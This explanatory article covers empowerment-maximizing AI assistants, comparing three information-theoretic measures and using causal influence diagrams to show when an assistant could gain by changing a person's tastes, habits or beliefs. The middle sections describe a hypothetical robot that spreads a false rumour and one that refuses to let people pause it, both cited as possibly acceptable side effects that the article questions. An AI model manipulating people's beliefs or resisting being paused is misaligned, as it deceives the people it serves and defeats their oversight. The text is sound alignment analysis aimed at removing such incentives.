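# Path-specific objectives for assistants that maximize human empowerment

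## Assistants that maximize human empowerment

In artificial intelligence research, human empowerment is a measure, usually in bits, of how much a person's actions can determine what happens next. An empowerment-maximizing assistant is a robot or piece of software whose objective is to raise that measure for the person it works with. Its designers do not tell it what the person wants, and it does not try to find out. It moves obstacles, opens doors or writes the routine parts of a computer program, on the theory that someone with more options will get more of whatever they want. Because the measure can depend on the person as well as their surroundings, an assistant may also raise it by changing the person. A path-specific objective, which counts only the effects of an action that occur through chosen causal paths, is one possible way to prevent this. Whether it would work depends a good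 deal on which of several measures of empowerment the assistant maximizes.

### Why leave the goal out

The obvious way to build a helpful machine is to have it infer what a person wants and pursue it. Researchers often formalize this as an assistance game, in which the person and the machine share a reward function that only the person knows. In *When Empowerment Disempowers*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) describe the standard worry that inferred reward functions are often wrong, and that optimizing even a slightly wrong one can lead to unsafe behaviour. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) point out that inference is also hard because people may act poorly by the standard of their own goals, may not know those goals, and may change them.

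Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (Assistance via Empowerment), showed how goal inference can fail in a small simulated grid. A simulated person walks greedily toward a goal square, but blocks that only the assistant can move stand in the way. The assistant sees the person and the blocks but not the goal. With the person in the centre of the grid and a block on each side, goal inference succeeded in every trial when the assistant had a list of two candidate goals that included the true one. Success fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from the list, and to 50% when the list held every square of the grid.

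In the failed trials, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and pushed a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and stopped. With the person standing still, the assistant got no new evidence, so its guess never improved and the trial ended at the 1,000-step limit. An assistant that maximized empowerment succeeded in every trial from the same starting position, without a list.

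However, the person needed 4.8 steps on average with the empowerment assistant, compared with 2.57 when the assistant inferred the goal from a short, correct list of possible goals. Du and colleagues accept that goal inference is better when the possible goals are few and known. The argument for empowerment therefore depends on the claim that assistants will usually lack such a list. That claim looks plausible for a general-purpose assistant, but not for a robot that fetches one of two tools.

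They also have a reason to maximize empowerment even when the person's goal is perfectly known. Suppose someone wants to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could clear a path, or it could pick the person up and carry them. Both achieve the goal, but only clearing the path lets the person get down the hallway themselves.

### Three measures

The oldest measures of empowerment rest on mutual information, which is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let A be the person's action and Y some later state of the world. Then

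I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

where H, the entropy, is uncertainty in bits: 1 bit for a fair coin, 2 bits for four equally likely outcomes. H(Y | A) is the uncertainty about the later state that remains once one knows what the person did. If the action makes no difference to the outcome, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero.

**Channel capacity.** Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), treat the world as a communication channel. The agent transmits a signal by acting, and the later state is what comes out at the other end. Empowerment is then the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions could produce:

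C = max over p(a) of I(A; Y)

Here p(a) is a probability distribution over actions. In the original definition, A is a sequence of n actions, and Y is the agent's own sensor reading n steps later. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment — An Introduction*, describe empowerment as how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

The word "reliably" matters in that description, as a simple case shows. A person has four buttons, and each always produces a different result. If the person presses all four equally often, H(Y) is 2 bits. The button determines the result, so H(Y | A) is 0. The capacity is 2 bits, since no other pattern of presses can convey more with four outcomes.

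If the machine is rewired so that every button produces one of the four results at random, the results are as varied as before, and H(Y) is still 2 bits. But knowing the button no longer helps predict the result, so H(Y | A) is also 2 bits and the capacity is 0. In an intermediate case, each button works half the time and otherwise produces one of the four results at random. The intended result then has probability 5/8, and each of the others has probability 1/8. H(Y | A) is about 1.55 bits, which leaves a capacity of about 0.45 bits. Unreliability therefore reduces capacity sharply, since buttons that produce the intended result five times in eight have less than a quarter of the capacity of buttons that always do.

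**Effective empowerment.** Channel capacity does not depend on what the person is in the habit of doing, because the maximum runs over every possible way of choosing. That makes it awkward to estimate from data, since data show only what people in fact do. Myers and colleagues therefore drop the maximum. Their effective empowerment is the mutual information between the actions the person actually tends to take and later states, added up over time:

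E = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ · I(Aₜ; Y | xₜ)

Here xₜ is the state at time t, and Y is the state a random number of steps later. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the further ahead Y tends to lie and the more weight the later terms carry. The sum over time gives the assistant a reason to act now so that the person's actions will have more effect later.

In the earlier example with four reliable buttons, effective empowerment for a single press is 2 bits, the same as capacity, if the person presses the buttons equally often. If the person presses one button 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, it drops to about 0.85 bits, although the machine hasn't changed.

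Myers and colleagues also prove that, for a person who picks better actions more often than worse ones, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward that person obtains. High empowerment therefore guarantees some level of average reward. The proof assumes that every state is reachable, that the horizon is long, and that the possible reward functions are spread evenly. The last assumption deserves the most attention because the guarantee is about an average over all those reward functions, so it does not ensure that a given person with particular goals ends up better off.

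**Goal-attainment power.** Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals, which is a large part of what anyone means by power. Their alternative, which they first set out in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), takes a long list of possible goals and asks of each how well a modelled person would do at reaching it:

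W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, with the sum over every possible goal g

V(g) is the probability that the person would attain g if they tried. The 2026 version discounts this probability for delay and uses different letters. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, and the authors favour 2. Someone who can attain any of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, so the four reliable buttons again give 2 bits.

The exponent ζ lowers goal-attainment power when outcomes depend on chance. Heitzig and Potham compare a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can choose between two coin tosses. With ζ = 2, the certain outcomes give log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The coin tosses, with four possible results at probability 1/2 each, give log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. Channel capacity is 1 bit in both cases, because each person picks one of two distinguishable options. Goal-attainment power is about 0.64 bits for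 the buttons that work half the time and −2 bits for the completely random buttons. The 2025 formula allows negative values when a person has very little control.

The other important difference is that V(g) comes from a model of how the person behaves, mistakes included. An assistant that maximized channel capacity would offer as many options as it could. Heitzig and Potham calculate that their assistant would stop at roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) options, where β measures how consistently the person picks the best one. With β = 2 and ζ = 2, the limit is about six. Beyond that point, each extra option makes the person so much more likely to choose wrongly that their power falls.

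### What researchers have built

Du and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to use the idea successfully with real people in an assistance task. They tested it in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but was not given the flags' location. True empowerment took too long to compute during play, so they simulated ten random continuations from each state and used the variance of the lander's final positions as a proxy. One copilot was rewarded only for landing, and the other also received a small bonus for this variance.

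Twenty participants played 50 rounds with each copilot, in counterbalanced order and without knowing how the two differed. The bonus nearly doubled their landing rate, from 17% to 33%, and participants agreed that the copilot made parts of the task easier. Although control is the method's selling point, the increase in participants' sense of having enough control, from 3.6 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The player and copilot steer the same craft, and the variance bonus rewards states from which the craft could end up in many places, whoever is steering, so it does not measure the player's influence in particular. When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

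The variance bonus also scales badly. On harder versions of the block-moving grid it did worse than an assistant that moved at random, as Myers and colleagues found when they tested it against their own method, Empowerment via Successor Representations. A successor representation is a learned summary of which states tend to follow from the current one. The method trains neural networks to match each situation with the states that really followed it, as against states from other moments. One network receives the person's action as an input and another does not. The difference between their scores estimates

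log [ P(y | x, a) / P(y | x) ]

that is, how much more probable the later state y was given the person's action a than it was without that knowledge. On average this log ratio is exactly the mutual information in effective empowerment. The assistant takes it as a reward and learns by trial and error.

The main test used three kitchens in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In the most cramped kitchen, the new method scored 91.3, against 39.2 for an assistant that inferred the person's reward. Random movement scored 69.3 there, so the reward-inference baseline was evidently weak, and the margin over random movement is more informative. In the other two kitchens, the new method scored 72.0 against 59.4 for random movement, and 8.4 against 6.0. All the people in these experiments were simulated. The Overcooked partner was a program that imitated recorded play, and the authors list the lack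 of tests with real people as a limitation.

Heitzig and Potham tested goal-attainment power in a smaller experiment, with a robot and a simulated person in a grid where a locked door separated the person from part of the grid. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical.

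*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies empowerment to language models with a method called Empower. The assistant suggests the next stretch of code while a programmer types. It can write whatever is easy to predict, because writing that code gives the programmer almost no influence over what follows. It should stop when the programmer's next words become hard to predict, because the programmer is probably making a decision there.

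To train the assistant, the researchers take a finished program and cut it at a random point. A language model computes the probability of the text after the cut, extending it one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The researchers keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, and they train the assistant to produce that stretch and then stop. In the study with live programmers, the threshold works out to 1/16, about 6%.

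Empower is less closely connected to effective empowerment than its name suggests. It estimates the entropy of the programmer's next token from one sample, and that entropy is an upper bound on the mutual information between the token and the future text. Low entropy therefore shows that the token has little influence, but high entropy doesn't show that it has much. For example, the name of a throwaway variable is hard to predict but changes nothing. Empower has the assistant write the predictable text and leaves the rest to the programmer, without any guarantee that the rest matters.

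The abstract of the conference version of *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes its method, Empower, as needing only examples of human-written text. But in the experiments, a language model called Gemma wrote the training solutions to 4,138 programming problems. Gemma also played the programmer in the simulated tests, where Empower raised the success rate by an average of 192% over a baseline with ordinary fine-tuning.

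The live study had 18 participants. Each worked on a Python problem alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. Fourteen of the 18 (78%) said they would enjoy using Empower more in practice. The reported p-value of 0.015 matches a one-sided test; a two-sided test would give about 0.03. Participants accepted 8.08% of Empower's suggestions and 6.18% of the other assistant's, and they later deleted less of what they had accepted from Empower. On relevance, 61% favoured Empower, which is well within chance.

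This is decent evidence that programmers like the assistant, but weaker evidence that they like it because of empowerment. The alternative was the same language model without the training, and its suggestions were nearly twice as long and came about 60% more often. Programmers might also have preferred an assistant that simply interrupted less. Ellis and colleagues built baselines with ordinary fine-tuning, but tested them only with simulated programmers.

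### The surroundings and the person

The scores in the button example depended on facts about the machine, such as whether a button works, and facts about the person, such as whether they press the same button 85% of the time. To keep these separate, we can write the state of the modelled world as a pair (S, Z). The internal state Z is the person's preferences, habits and beliefs. The environment state S is everything else, such as tools, money, doors and information sources. For example, an encyclopedia is part of S, but what its owner believes after reading it is part of Z. The person's body is also part of S, because a broken leg limits what someone can do without being a preference, habit or belief.

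The papers behind the three measures do not divide the world in quite this way. Klyubin and colleagues define what an agent does entirely by what it perceives, and they allow the outcome Y to include the agent's memory, in which case a new memory counts as an effect of action just as a moved block does. Myers and colleagues use a single state for person and robot together. Heitzig and Potham come closer to a separation because they model people's behaviour separately from the world, but in their model behaviour at any moment can still depend on the state the robot has helped to bring about. In Empower the separation is a by-product of the training method, because the researchers compute every probability from stored text before training begins, so nothing the assistant later does to a programmer can change the scores it learned from.

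## How a change in the person raises the score

An assistant can gain by changing someone's preferences, habits or beliefs only if these affect the measure it maximizes. Which of them do depends on the measure, as the example of a small kitchen shows.

Suppose a person can cook four dishes: pasta, curry, soup and an omelette. Every recipe works if they follow it. They cook pasta on 85% of evenings and each of the other dishes on 5%. The table gives the score in bits for a single dinner. Only the person changes from row to row. The figures come from the formulas, not from experiments. For goal-attainment power, each dish is one possible goal and ζ is 2.

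| The person | Channel capacity | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooks what they want, which is usually pasta | 2 | 0.85 | 2 |
| Cooks what they want, and wants each dish equally often | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rolls a four-sided die, whatever they want | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Usually cooks pasta, one dinner in five purely out of habit | 2 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| Usually cooks pasta, and has confused the recipes for curry and soup | 2 | 0.85 | 1 |

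### Channel capacity

Capacity is 2 bits throughout, since it doesn't depend on how the person actually chooses. Du and colleagues call the distribution in the formula a "probing" distribution and say that it never generates anyone's behaviour. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, extend capacity to people who adjust their choices as they see what happens. There too, the best way of choosing is "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction about the person.

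The person's mind can still affect capacity through the definition of an outcome. If Y is what the person perceives, then someone who can't tell curry from soup has three distinguishable outcomes and a capacity of log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Training their palate would raise it to 2 bits. This definition also permits less useful gains. *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, an online essay in favour of AI that empowers people, notes that in a world made of text, a command that echoes whatever one types would nearly maximize the capacity between actions and perceptions. The essay suggests measuring influence on the state of the world instead. But a person's mind is part of the world, so changing it can still raise capacity unless the modeller leaves mental states out of Y.

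The score also depends on how the modeller defines an action. If "cook curry" counts as an action, someone who knows only two of the four recipes has a capacity of 1 bit, and lessons in the other two would double it. If the actions are hand movements, the movements that produce a curry are available even to someone who has never heard of the dish, so the lessons add nothing. In the essay's more striking example, some fairly short string of keystrokes would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, so a naive calculation of capacity treats the money as already yours.

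A person's preferences don't affect their capacity at a single moment, but they can affect the score when an assistant plans ahead. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare scores at one fixed state, and they note that a deployed objective would add up the scores of the states that actually occur. Those states depend partly on what the person wants. If someone cooks pasta every night, their curry spices go stale, and next month their capacity is 1.58 bits. An assistant that maximizes capacity over the whole month could buy fresh spices or persuade the person to have curry more often, and the formula would score both options equally.

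### Effective empowerment

The person's dinners follow the same pattern as the uneven button presses, so effective empowerment is again 0.85 bits. Anyone who sees the dish knows what the person chose, so the mutual information is simply the entropy of their choices:

I(A; Y) = H(A) = −0.85 log₂ 0.85 − 3 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.85 bits

If the assistant persuades the person to choose each option equally often, H(A) rises to 2 bits. The score more than doubles, although the kitchen is unchanged.

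The same thing can happen wherever people are predictable. The entropy limit that Ellis and colleagues use for programmers applies to everyone, so someone with settled tastes has a low score however good their surroundings are. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a second limit: the information that passes from a person's real actions to what happens can't exceed capacity, because capacity is the maximum over all ways of choosing, including the person's real one. So for any single choice, the most an assistant could gain by changing only how the person chooses is the gap between capacity and effective empowerment, which is 1.15 bits in the kitchen example.

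The incentive grows over many dinners. If later states preserve a record of each dinner (in a diary, say) and γ is 0.9, the assistant has to win the argument only once to raise the discounted total from about 8.5 bits to 20.

The person is not necessarily worse off afterwards. Someone who cooks pasta out of inertia might be grateful for the push. But effective empowerment is 0.85 bits whether the person loves pasta or is stuck in a rut, so an assistant maximizing it has no reason to find out which. A high score also doesn't show that people are getting what they want, since someone who decides by rolling a die scores the full 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define a separate quantity, goal revelation, as the mutual information between a person's goal and what subsequently happens. It is zero for the die-roller, because the roll doesn't depend on what they want to eat.

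Beliefs can affect effective empowerment by changing what people choose, but their accuracy makes no difference. A person who has confused the recipes for curry and soup still scores 0.85 bits, because each choice leads to a distinct result, though not the intended one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove something similar for goal revelation. If every goal leads to the outcome that belongs to some other goal, an observer can learn just as much about the person's goal, but the person's chance of achieving it falls to zero.

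This is a practical concern because, according to *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), recent work on assistance without goal inference uses approximations of effective empowerment as its objective. However, there is little evidence that such an assistant would persuade people. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* could not persuade the simulated cook of anything. At most, it could bring about situations in which the cook's choices happened to vary more. The kitchen calculation therefore shows what the objective rewards, but not whether a trained assistant would discover it.

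### Goal-attainment power

V(g) is the chance of success if the person tries, so how often they have the goal doesn't affect their goal-attainment power. Someone who nearly always wants pasta and someone who wants each dish equally often both score 2 bits. Heitzig and Potham make it an axiom that power may depend on how attainable the various goals are, but not on which goals they are.

Heitzig and Potham also keep people's actual wants out of the robot's predictions. In their 2025 version, the robot predicts what people will do next by averaging over goals drawn uniformly at random. It therefore wouldn't expect pasta every night, and it would have no reason to rescue the curry spices by changing the person's tastes. But it also predicts this particular person rather badly. Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the robot learns what people want and weights the goals accordingly.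 That would make the robot more useful, but it would also bring back the incentive to change those wants. In the kitchen, the weighted score would go up if the person stopped wanting the two dishes they always get wrong.

Habits and mistakes matter even without such weights, because they affect V(g). In the Heitzig and Potham model of 2025, a person acts from habit with some probability and otherwise chooses better options more often than worse ones. Suppose that on one evening in five the person makes pasta without thinking, whatever they had planned. Then V is 1 for pasta and 0.8 for each of the other dishes, so

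W = log₂(1 + 3 × 0.8²) ≈ 1.55 bits

Breaking the habit would raise this to 2 bits. The measure is more selective here than effective empowerment because it rewards the assistant for breaking someone's habit but not for changing a taste they act on deliberately.

The consistency parameter β has a similar effect. If the person chooses among the four dishes with β = 2, they get the one they want about 71% of the time, and their power is 1.02 bits. With β = 3, they get it about 87% of the time, and their power is 1.60 bits. Heitzig and Potham point out that β may vary with the situation, which gives the robot an incentive to choose situations in which people are more rational. They want this incentive because they hope such a robot would improve people's thinking. Better sleep or a clearer menu might well do that. But β measures only how reliably a person's actions serve a given goal, so someone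 who has stopped having second thoughts about their goals could score just as well as someone who thinks clearly.

In the 2025 model, a person's own estimate of their chances of attaining their goals guides their choices, but the robot's estimate determines the score. Convincing someone that they are powerful therefore doesn't raise the score by itself. A false belief raises it only if people who act on it attain more goals than they otherwise would.

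Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without formal analysis, that their robot might give people incorrect beliefs about each other's behaviour if it could do so and if correct beliefs would reduce what people can attain. They have in mind situations where everyone predicts everyone else correctly, responds sensibly, and ends up with a poor result. For example, suppose ten families fish the same lake. Each would overfish if it expected no neighbour to report it, and in fact none would. The robot spreads a rumour that neighbours do report overfishing. The families hold back, the fish survive, and next year every family can attain more than it could have if it had known the truth.

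Whether this is a fault, Heitzig and Potham are unsure. They list the manipulation of beliefs alongside other possible side effects, including a robot that refuses to let people pause it. Since these things occur only when they increase total human power as measured, they say, it is not clear that they are undesirable. There is something to this. The families do keep their fish, and plenty of people approve of dummy speed cameras. But the argument takes for granted that the measure has captured everything important about power, and Heitzig and Potham say elsewhere in the same paper that it almost certainly hasn't. For instance, the families might have set up a real system for reporting overfishing. They won't, because they believe they already have one. (Heitzig and Potham also suggest a penalty on such false beliefs.)

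*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants in practice, starts by defining a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate. On this definition, the rumour would disempower the families however many fish it saved. The study does not treat every change in behaviour as disempowering, even where the person loses a skill. Effective empowerment is nearly the reverse, because it depends on what people habitually do and not on whether their beliefs are true.

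### Preferences that give options up

Many of the things people care about most involve giving up options, but all of this assumes that people would like more options, or at least wouldn't mind having them. Suppose someone chooses evenly among the four dishes, two of which contain meat, and then vows never to eat meat again. They now choose evenly between the two meatless dishes. Their effective empowerment has fallen from 2 bits to 1, and an assistant could restore the lost bit by talking them out of the vow. Capacity remains at 2 bits, because they could still cook meat.

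The score for goal-attainment power depends on how the modeller treats the vow. If the vow is part of what the person wants, they would still succeed if they tried to make a meat dish, so the score remains 2 bits. If the vow is a rule the person follows whatever their goal, two of the four goals become unattainable and the score is 1 bit. The formula doesn't determine which description is right, though people who keep vows might say the second is closer to what a vow is.

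Myers and colleagues discuss a harder case as a safety risk. A family that has a child has far fewer choices about where to go on holiday, yet nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason. Having a child changes the family's surroundings as well as its preferences. The family loses money, free evenings and spare bedrooms, so a forward-looking assistant might have a reason to interfere under any of the three measures.

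One reply is that commitments often protect options. A person who makes it impossible for themselves to buy an addictive drug gives up one choice and may keep many others. That's true, but only a measure that allows for human weakness can reflect it. Capacity assumes the best possible pattern of choices, under which the person would never become addicted, so locking the drug away counts as a pure loss. Goal-attainment power can count it as a gain if the model of the person includes the addiction. The reply also works only when a commitment protects enough later options to make up for those it removes, which is not true of a vow of poverty that leaves someone poor.

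### Values that drift

*Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* defends the opposite view, and the discussion beneath it covers many of the same points. The essay starts from instrumental convergence, which means that agents with very different long-term goals tend to seek the same means first, such as money, knowledge and influence. An AI that secures those means for people wouldn't need a detailed model of their values. The essay also claims that human values change over time, and that the values furthest from empowerment are the most likely to change. An AI that held on to today's values could therefore do great harm, while having more options should be useful to people whatever they come to value.

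Some readers thought this got the matter backwards. One agreed that such values might drift, but argued that they also determine whether the distant future is worth having. The reader said that people want their values to develop out of the ones they have now, which is different from having an AI delete them. The same reader asked how an empowerment formula would distinguish a good plan from a bad one. In the good plan, an AI spends Monday gathering resources and hands them to the person on Tuesday. In the bad plan, it spends Monday brainwashing the person to crave power, and from Tuesday onwards the person is better at gathering resources for themselves.

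The author answered that an AI more capable than any human would do better to create the wealth itself. That answer is about which option takes less effort, and it could well be right about wealth. It doesn't help in the kitchen, where a conversation takes less effort than almost anything the assistant could do to the room. The essay describes using clever words to steer people towards greater empowerment as a fairly easy gain. The author also accepts that an AI might eventually alter people's minds if those minds became the main limit on their power, but expects such changes to be in their long-term interest.

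Another reader argued that this kind of AI's objective ignores what people use their power for and favors leaving it unused, since using power often means spending it. People who want power as an end in itself would suit this objective best, so everyone would end up wanting that, whatever values they started with. The author disagreed, arguing that an AI that maximizes someone's long-term empowerment is helping with their long-term goals, whatever those are, and so has no incentive to change them. The author added that the AI must also preserve the person's identity, or there is no longer anyone to empower. This second point did not reassure the reader, because an AI could treat identity as a constraint and search for the most powerful being that still counts as that person.

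The formulas partly support each of them. At a single moment, capacity and goal-attainment power don't depend on the person's goals, so an assistant gains nothing by changing those goals. The author, who defines empowerment as capacity, is right about that case. But effective empowerment does depend on the person's goals, and so does capacity added up over a lifetime, as the stale spices example showed, so an assistant can gain by changing them. Even where that incentive is absent, the score gives an assistant no reason to protect a person's values from the side effects of its other actions.

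The author also conceded that empowerment always favours the long term over the short, so an AI might have an incentive to change how heavily a person discounts the future until it matched the AI's own rate. The author proposed using learned human values for the short term and empowerment for the long term, which is why the title says "almost". But learning human values is the task that empowerment was supposed to make unnecessary. And how much someone cares about this year compared with the next thirty has a good deal to do with whether they spend their savings, change careers or have a child.

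## Causal influence diagrams and the incentive to control a person's mind

We had to compute a score for each kind of person to find out whether an assistant could gain by changing the person in the kitchen. That takes a formula and a full set of numbers, which nobody has for a real household. A causal influence diagram requires much less information. It is a graph of what affects what, with special nodes for an agent's decisions and utilities. The graph alone can sometimes show that the agent has nothing to gain by influencing some part of the world.

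### Building a diagram

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega et al., 2019) uses the example of an app that recommends how many calories its user should eat. The recommendation is a decision node, because the app chooses it. The user's fitness is a utility node, because the app tries to maximize it. The user's physical activity and the step count on their fitness tracker are chance nodes, because the app neither chooses them nor tries to maximize them.

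Arrows run from cause to effect. Activity affects both the step count and fitness, and the recommendation affects fitness. An arrow into a decision is an information link, which shows what information the agent has when it chooses. Here the link runs from the step count to the recommendation, since the app has access to the step count but not the activity. The arrows cannot form a loop, so anything that changes over time needs a separate node for each moment.

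The arrows show that one thing depends on another, but not how. The modeller therefore gives every node except the decision a structural function, which computes the node's value from the nodes with arrows into it and a random term for whatever the diagram leaves out. The step count might be 1,300 times the kilometres walked, plus an error. The diagram and its functions together make a structural causal influence model. The agent chooses the rule for the decision, called a policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected utility.

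Structural functions also let us calculate the effect of an intervention. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant value x and leaves the other functions unchanged. This is different from observing that X equals x. Someone whose tracker shows 20,000 steps has probably been active. If they strapped the tracker to their dog, the step count would be just as high and the app would recommend just as much food, but their own activity would not change.

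### The instrumental control incentive

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use interventions to define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can gain utility by influencing a variable on the way to its goal. Call the decision D, the utility U and the variable X. Suppose the agent follows an optimal policy. Leave its decision as it is, but set X to the value it would have had if the agent had chosen some other option d. Write X_d for that value and U(X_d) for the utility that results. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and under every optimal policy,

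E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

where E is the expected value and o is what the agent has observed.

Suppose the kitchen assistant maximizes effective empowerment for a single dinner. It can persuade the person to choose each dish equally often, or it can say nothing. Persuasion is optimal and scores 2 bits. If the assistant still tries to persuade the person, but the person's tastes are set to what they would have been if it had said nothing, the score is 0.85 bits. Because the scores differ, the assistant has an incentive to control the person's tastes.

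Because the definition uses "≠" and not "<", it also covers an agent whose score could only fall if the person's beliefs changed. Suppose the assistant maximizes goal-attainment power and can either say nothing or mislead the person into confusing the recipes for curry and soup. Saying nothing is optimal and scores 2 bits. With the person's beliefs set to the confused ones, the score is 1 bit. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the person's beliefs, even though it leaves them alone. An objective that removed this incentive would also remove the assistant's reason not to mislead the person.

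Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision D admits an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a directed path runs from D through X to a utility node U. If no path leads from D to X, choosing d instead would not change X, and if none leads from X to U, changing X would not change U, so in either case the two sides of the formula are equal. For the converse, they construct a model in which D is 0 or 1 and every node on the path copies the node before it. The optimal decision is then 1, and setting X to the value it would have had under 0 reduces the utility from 1 to 0.

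"Admits" means that some set of structural functions consistent with the arrows would produce the incentive, though the real functions might not. Suppose the most the kitchen assistant can do is replace the person's taste for pasta with an equally strong taste for curry. The person would cook curry on 85% of evenings, and effective empowerment would still be 0.85 bits, so the assistant would have no incentive to change the person's taste even though the diagram contains the path. Carey (2024) adds in his doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, that how often an incentive is present when the diagram allows one is still an open question. The arrows also don't show how strong an incentive is. The criterion is therefore most useful when it finds no path.

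### Recommending posts

The main safety example in *Agent Incentives* is a system that chooses which posts to show someone and gets its utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. They also influence the person's opinions, which affect clicks too. The diagram has separate nodes for the person's original opinions and for a model of those opinions, which the system consults when it chooses posts. The system might well benefit from controlling the original opinions, but no arrow leads to them from the posts. The influenced opinions lie on a path from posts to clicks, so the diagram admits an incentive to control them.

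In an invented example, a user starts out clicking on 50% of recipes and 40% of angry political posts. A run of political posts makes the user angrier, and they then click on 60% of such posts. The optimal policy is to show political posts. If we keep those posts but set the user's opinions to what they would have been after a run of recipes, the click rate falls to 40%, so there is an incentive to control the user's opinions.

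Everitt and colleagues propose basing the system's utility on predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separately trained model would predict the clicks from the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the predicted clicks, so the system still has a reason to choose posts the user would like. But the influenced opinions no longer have an arrow to the utility, which removes the path through them. In the example, recipes now score 50% and political posts 40%, so the system shows recipes.

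This works only if the model predicts what the original user would click on. If its training data come from people who have already scrolled through a hundred angry posts, the predictions will include the effect of the anger. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict the clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. Carey uses a slightly different utility, the clicks a user would make if they held the opinions they would have after seeing inert posts that change nobody's mind. He classes this as a path-specific objective because it ignores a decision's effects along some paths. Both versions also need a suitable model of the user, which is difficult to obtain.

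### The assistant's diagram

An empowering assistant needs a more complicated diagram than a recommender, because the person acts on the world too. We can derive one from the division into environment state and internal state and from the definitions of the three measures. It has six nodes:

- D, the assistant's action, which is the decision node;
- S, the environment state just afterwards;
- Z, the person's internal state;
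- A, what the person then does;
- S′, the environment state after the person has acted;
- U, the empowerment score for the position the person is then in.

The assistant can affect both S and Z. S affects Z, because people notice and read things. S and Z both affect A, since what someone cooks depends on what they want and whether they have a pot. S and A together determine S′, and the score depends on S′ and Z. A is a chance node even though the person chooses it, because the diagram is about the assistant's incentives. Its structural function describes how this person tends to behave.

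There is no arrow from A to U because mutual information depends on everything the person might do and how likely they are to do it, so it can't be computed from one dinner. The possible actions in the formula are part of the structural function for U, while A is the dinner the person actually cooks. That dinner still affects the score because it changes the kitchen, for example by using up the spices.

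Six directed paths lead from the assistant's action to the score:

| Path | An example in the kitchen | Passes through Z? |
|---|---|---|
| D → S → S′ → U | The assistant repairs the stove, which still works next week. | No |
| D → S → A → S′ → U | The assistant supplies a pot. The person can now make the soup they had already planned, and freezes the leftover stock. | No |
| D → S → Z → A → S′ → U | The person notices new spices on the counter, starts cooking curry, and keeps the spices in supply. | Yes |
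| D → S → Z → U | The assistant leaves a cookbook out. The person reads it and stops confusing curry with soup. | Yes |
| D → Z → A → S′ → U | The assistant talks the person into having curry more often, so they buy fresh spices. | Yes |
| D → Z → U | The assistant talks the person out of nearly always choosing pasta. | Yes |

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, sort the paths in a recommender's diagram in much the same way. They accept paths that run only through the system's record of the user's clicks and object to those that run through the user's hidden interests.

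Not every measure has all six paths. Effective empowerment does, because Z determines how often the person chooses each dish. If the modeller defines actions as hand movements and leaves mental states out of the outcome, channel capacity has no arrow from Z to U, so the paths that end in Z → U disappear. The two that run from Z through the person's action remain, as in the stale spices example.

When the score measures goal-attainment power, the diagram has an arrow to the score from habits and beliefs but not from preferences. Preferences can still affect the score through what the person does, and a diagram of the real kitchen would show that path. Heitzig and Potham's robot averages over random goals when it predicts behaviour, so a diagram of its own model would leave the path out.

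The paths are also harder to separate than the table suggests. The new pot helps with soup the person had already planned, but if they decide to make soup only after seeing the pot, the effect passes through Z, because noticing the pot is a change in belief. Much ordinary help works in both ways at once. The direct arrow from D to Z is also a simplification, since anything the assistant says must reach the person through the air or a screen. If a modeller included the screen in S, the arrow would go through S, but the path would still pass through Z.

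A real assistant acts many times. Everitt and colleagues note that one decision node can stand for the choice of a whole policy. Carey shows that one can also study each decision separately, treating the others as chance nodes. If no path runs from that decision through X to the utility, the decision has no instrumental control incentive on X, whatever policy the agent follows in its other decisions. But he warns that people may respond to an agent's policy as well as to its individual actions. Someone who learns that the assistant always replaces the spices may stop checking the cupboard, and the diagram above has no arrow for this effect.

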